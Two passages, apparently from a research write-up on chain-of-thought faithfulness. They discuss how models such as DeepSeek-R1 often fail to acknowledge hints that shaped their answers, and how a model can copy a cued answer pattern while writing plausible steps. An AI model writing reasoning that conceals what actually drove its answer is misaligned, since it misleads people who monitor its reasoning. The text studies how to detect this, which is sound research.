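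On a Boolean question, a reader could not tell from the written steps whether the model had been given a hint towards the right answer, because the correct steps are the same with or without one. In a study that Young cites, Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1 and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Steps that omit a helpful hint may still be accurate if the model worked out the answer without it.

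Longer expressions don't give the protection that Dhoot and colleagues found with complex hints. Their model needed steps to read the hint, but a model can follow a row of worked examples that all end in "(A)" without any calculation, however long the new expression is. A model that can't evaluate a tree of 32 constants without steps could still pick "(A)", write 30 correct operations and get the last one wrong. A program that checked every step would find that error, and asking each question several times with and without the cue would show how often the cue was responsible.
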